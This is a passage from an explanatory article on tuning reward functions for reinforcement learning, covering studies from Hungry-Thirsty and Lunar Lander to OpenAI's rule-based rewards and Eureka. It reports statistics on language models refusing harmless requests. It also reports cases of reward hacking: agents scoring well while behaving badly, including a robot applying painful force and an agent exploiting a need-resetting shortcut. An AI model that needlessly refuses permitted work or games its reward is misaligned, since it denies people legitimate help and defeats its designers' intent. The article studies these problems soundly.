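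| Distance to food | Reward per step, staying at the water | Reward per step, fetching food |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 9 steps | 0.45 | 0.38 |

In the hard layout the agent therefore stays at the water and never eats, because the 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty is too high. By the same calculation, any value below about 0.73 works when the food is three steps away, but the value has to be below about 0.38 when the food is nine steps away. A designer who tested only the easy layout would have no reason to lower the 0.5.

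Most participants (83%) chose values by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. The participant whose reward appears above was one of them, and remarked that an agent would rather collect points at the water than search for food. Almost everyone (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score.

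### Weights that suit only one learner

Tuning can also fit a reward to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained a simple learner on each of 5,196 reward functions, using a discount factor of 0.99, and ranked the rewards by the learner's true scores. When they repeated this with a discount factor of 0.8, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had rejected a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A reward counted as better under a lenient threshold of four more fed steps per episode, but some of the differences were much larger. One participant rejected a reward that averaged about 28 fed steps per episode of training with a standard algorithm, and submitted one that averaged 0.2 fed steps with the same algorithm.

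*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a handwritten reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had considered. The method infers the goals that could have led someone to write that reward, and uses them to plan cautiously in new situations. In Hungry-Thirsty, a value of 0.5 chosen with nearby food in mind would then be weak evidence of what to do when the food is far away.

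### Measuring agreement with a ranking

A designer can also test weights before training anything, by checking whether the reward ranks a set of runs as a person does. Muslimani and colleagues measure the agreement with their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which applies a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b to pairs of runs:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

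Suppose the delivery company ranks its four runs in the order shown below. The other columns give their ranks under three rewards.

| Run | Company | Counting parcels | Counting the fraction delivered | 10 parcels per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One collision | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Reckless | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Parked | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coefficient | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

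Four runs make six pairs. Each of the first two rewards ranks four pairs correctly and two incorrectly, so its coefficient is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. One encourages reckless driving and the other staying at the depot, but their coefficients are the same because every misranked pair counts equally.

A perfect coefficient does not determine the weight either, because any collision penalty between 2.5 and 31.7 parcels ranks these four runs correctly. Within that range, penalties below 10 rank a run of 100 parcels and five collisions above a run of 50 parcels and no collisions, and penalties above 10 reverse the order. Fitting weights to rankings therefore assumes that the ranked runs resemble the behaviour the reward will later be used to score.

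Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking different kinds of runs, such as runs by agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients calculated from 12 runs correlated highly with those calculated from 1,200.

The coefficient helped people choose between rewards in a study with 11 practitioners. Each saw an expert's ranking of 12 Hungry-Thirsty runs and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. A choice was successful if the reward produced better-performing agents. Participants succeeded 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and 93% of the time with the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues report this relative improvement as 41%. Participants also rated the work as less demanding with the coefficient.

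However, Muslimani and colleagues used the task's own score as the "expert", both to rank the runs and to judge the trained agents. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people use a ranking that is already correct, but it does not test whether a human expert's ranking would be good enough.

### Training on a smooth version

In a follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, another 11 practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had ranked the runs by comparing 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. All 11 could see how their weights scored each run, and six also saw the coefficient.

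Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. If one of the five rewards always worked and the other four never did, the average would be 20% and the standard error 0.20, the same as the reported figures. Participants who had the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

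To avoid this work, the researchers trained reward models on the comparisons directly. Training needs to know which small changes would help, but the coefficient stays constant until a pair changes order and then jumps. They replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

average over pairs of tanh(α × (G(better) − G(worse)))

G is the return, "better" and "worse" are the person's labels, and α controls how sharply the function rises from −1 to 1. Soft-TAC nearly ignores badly misranked pairs, unlike the usual alternative, cross-entropy training with the Bradley-Terry model. With α at 1, a pair that the reward misranks by 0.5 points has a slope of 0.79 under Soft-TAC and 0.62 under cross-entropy. When the error is 5 points, the slopes are 0.0002 and 0.99. Ignoring these pairs is useful if the person made a mistake, but harmful if the person was right and the reward was badly wrong. Soft-TAC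 is also sensitive to the scale of the whole reward, because multiplying all returns by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten.

In Lunar Lander, rewards fitted with Soft-TAC led to successful landings 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The environment's handwritten reward achieved 100%. In two other simulated control tasks, both methods also did much worse than the handwritten rewards.

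The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers labelled the faster lap in each of 1,429 pairs and used the labels to fit the weight on progress along the track, which was 1 by default. Fitting with cross-entropy lowered the weight to 0.5, because the pairs it could not rank correctly cancelled out the rest. Fitting with Soft-TAC raised it to 7, and the resulting driver averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 278 for cross-entropy and 276 for the default. The labelled pairs covered only 19 of the game's 552 cars. The researchers tested the driver in all 552, but on the same track.

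### Rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fitted the weights of a reward function for training a language model to refuse dangerous requests politely and answer harmless ones. They started with a reward model that scored helpfulness and added terms for simple statements about a response, such as that it apologises, judges the user or contains forbidden content. Another language model estimated the probability that each statement was true.

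R = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here each φ is a value computed from those estimates. To find the weights, the researchers generated examples of ideal, less good and unacceptable answers to the same prompts. For a dangerous request, the ideal answer might be a brief apology and refusal, a less good one might lecture the user, and an unacceptable one would provide the dangerous information. They then chose the weights that minimised

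average over pairs of max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

A pair adds nothing to this loss if the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 2 points and a dangerous answer 5. For the refusal to lead by 1, the weight on forbidden content must be −4 or lower. If the helpfulness scores doubled to 4 and 10, the weight would have to be −7 or lower. The fit therefore adjusts the weights on the new terms to the scale of the helpfulness scores. With so few weights, the fit takes minutes on a laptop.

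Human evaluators judged how often the trained models avoided unsafe answers and how often they avoided refusing harmless requests. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two rates.

| Training | Avoided unsafe answers | Avoided needless refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

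Training on human feedback produced the safest model, but it refused about one harmless request in seven. Rule-based rewards removed most of those refusals but made the model somewhat less safe. F1 treats the two kinds of error as equally important, which is itself a judgement about how to trade one against the other. A company that considered an unsafe answer ten times as bad as a needless refusal would prefer the model trained on human feedback if it received equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

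The method assumes people can write down what makes an answer good, which is easier for refusals than for essays. Fitting the weights also checks the ranking only on the example answers. During training, the model may produce a bad answer that is unlike any of the examples and still scores well, because the grading model misjudges it or no rule covers its fault.

### Rewards written by language models

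Language models can also write the terms and choose the weights. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a language model write several reward functions as code, trained a policy on each, and kept the one whose policy did best on the task. They then gave the language model a record of how each term had changed during training and had it write improved versions, with instructions to rescale any term whose values were much larger than the others'. Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

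The rescaling instruction catches some mistakes, such as a term in the wrong unit. But a large term may vary too little between runs to have much influence, or it may be large for good reason, as a collision penalty often is. Eureka automates trial and error, using the task score to determine whether a change helped.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares Eureka with several successors. Most of the rewards they produced were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights, with diminishing returns. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped, and feedback on individual terms was not one of them.

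A policy can also score highly on a task while behaving badly. On two tasks in which a humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of the 67 trained policies achieved at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

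In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by using a model that can interpret images to observe the trained policies. In one task, a humanoid had to push a package to a goal while keeping contact with it. The robot trained with Eureka threw the package. The one trained with their own system at first leaned on the package with its torso, so the system added a form of gating to the reward, in which forward movement counted only to the extent that both hands touched the package.

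Across four humanoid tasks, their system scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but it completed the tasks less often (42% of the time versus 52%). The instruction-following scores may be biased towards their system, because a language model assigned them and a model from the same company had guided the revisions.

### How many comparisons it takes

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had no score for how well a driver followed the instruction to win races while showing good sportsmanship. A language model wrote ten rewards per round and chose their weights, and the system trained drivers on five of them. A second model then compared the drivers in pairs, and a person commented on the winner. The second model agreed with human judges 74% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (79%). After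 four rounds, three of the system's ten runs had produced a driver that finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a champion-level driver trained on a reward that experts had refined by hand.

The system chose which five rewards to train on by calculating each candidate's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from the comparisons collected so far. In the researchers' tests, this filter needed about 100 comparisons before it could predict clearly better than chance which drivers would win later ones. Each run collected only ten comparisons per round, so the filter probably contributed little to the results.

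So few comparisons are unreliable because a reward can score well by chance. A reward that ranks pairs at random has an average coefficient of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n over n independent comparisons, which is 0.32 for ten comparisons and 0.10 for 100. With ten comparisons, a useless reward will often look better than a fairly good one. The 12 runs that were enough in Hungry-Thirsty are less of an exception than they seem, because ranking them fully gives 66 comparisons.

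The generated rewards in the Gran Turismo study differed mainly in their weights. When Ma and colleagues adjusted each reward's weights to match the best reward as closely as possible, the average correlation with the best reward rose to nearly 1. They concluded that better tuning of the weights might produce good drivers more consistently.

Even a thorough search can only test weights against behaviour that is possible during the search. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a 2026 paper, describes an automatic search over twelve parameters of a reward function that gives an agent credit for satisfying simulated needs. When the researchers retrained the agent with a new action that reset those needs without penalty, its learning collapsed, and it did worse than an agent trained on the task reward alone. The search could not have penalised reward functions that encouraged this action,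 because the action did not exist at the time.
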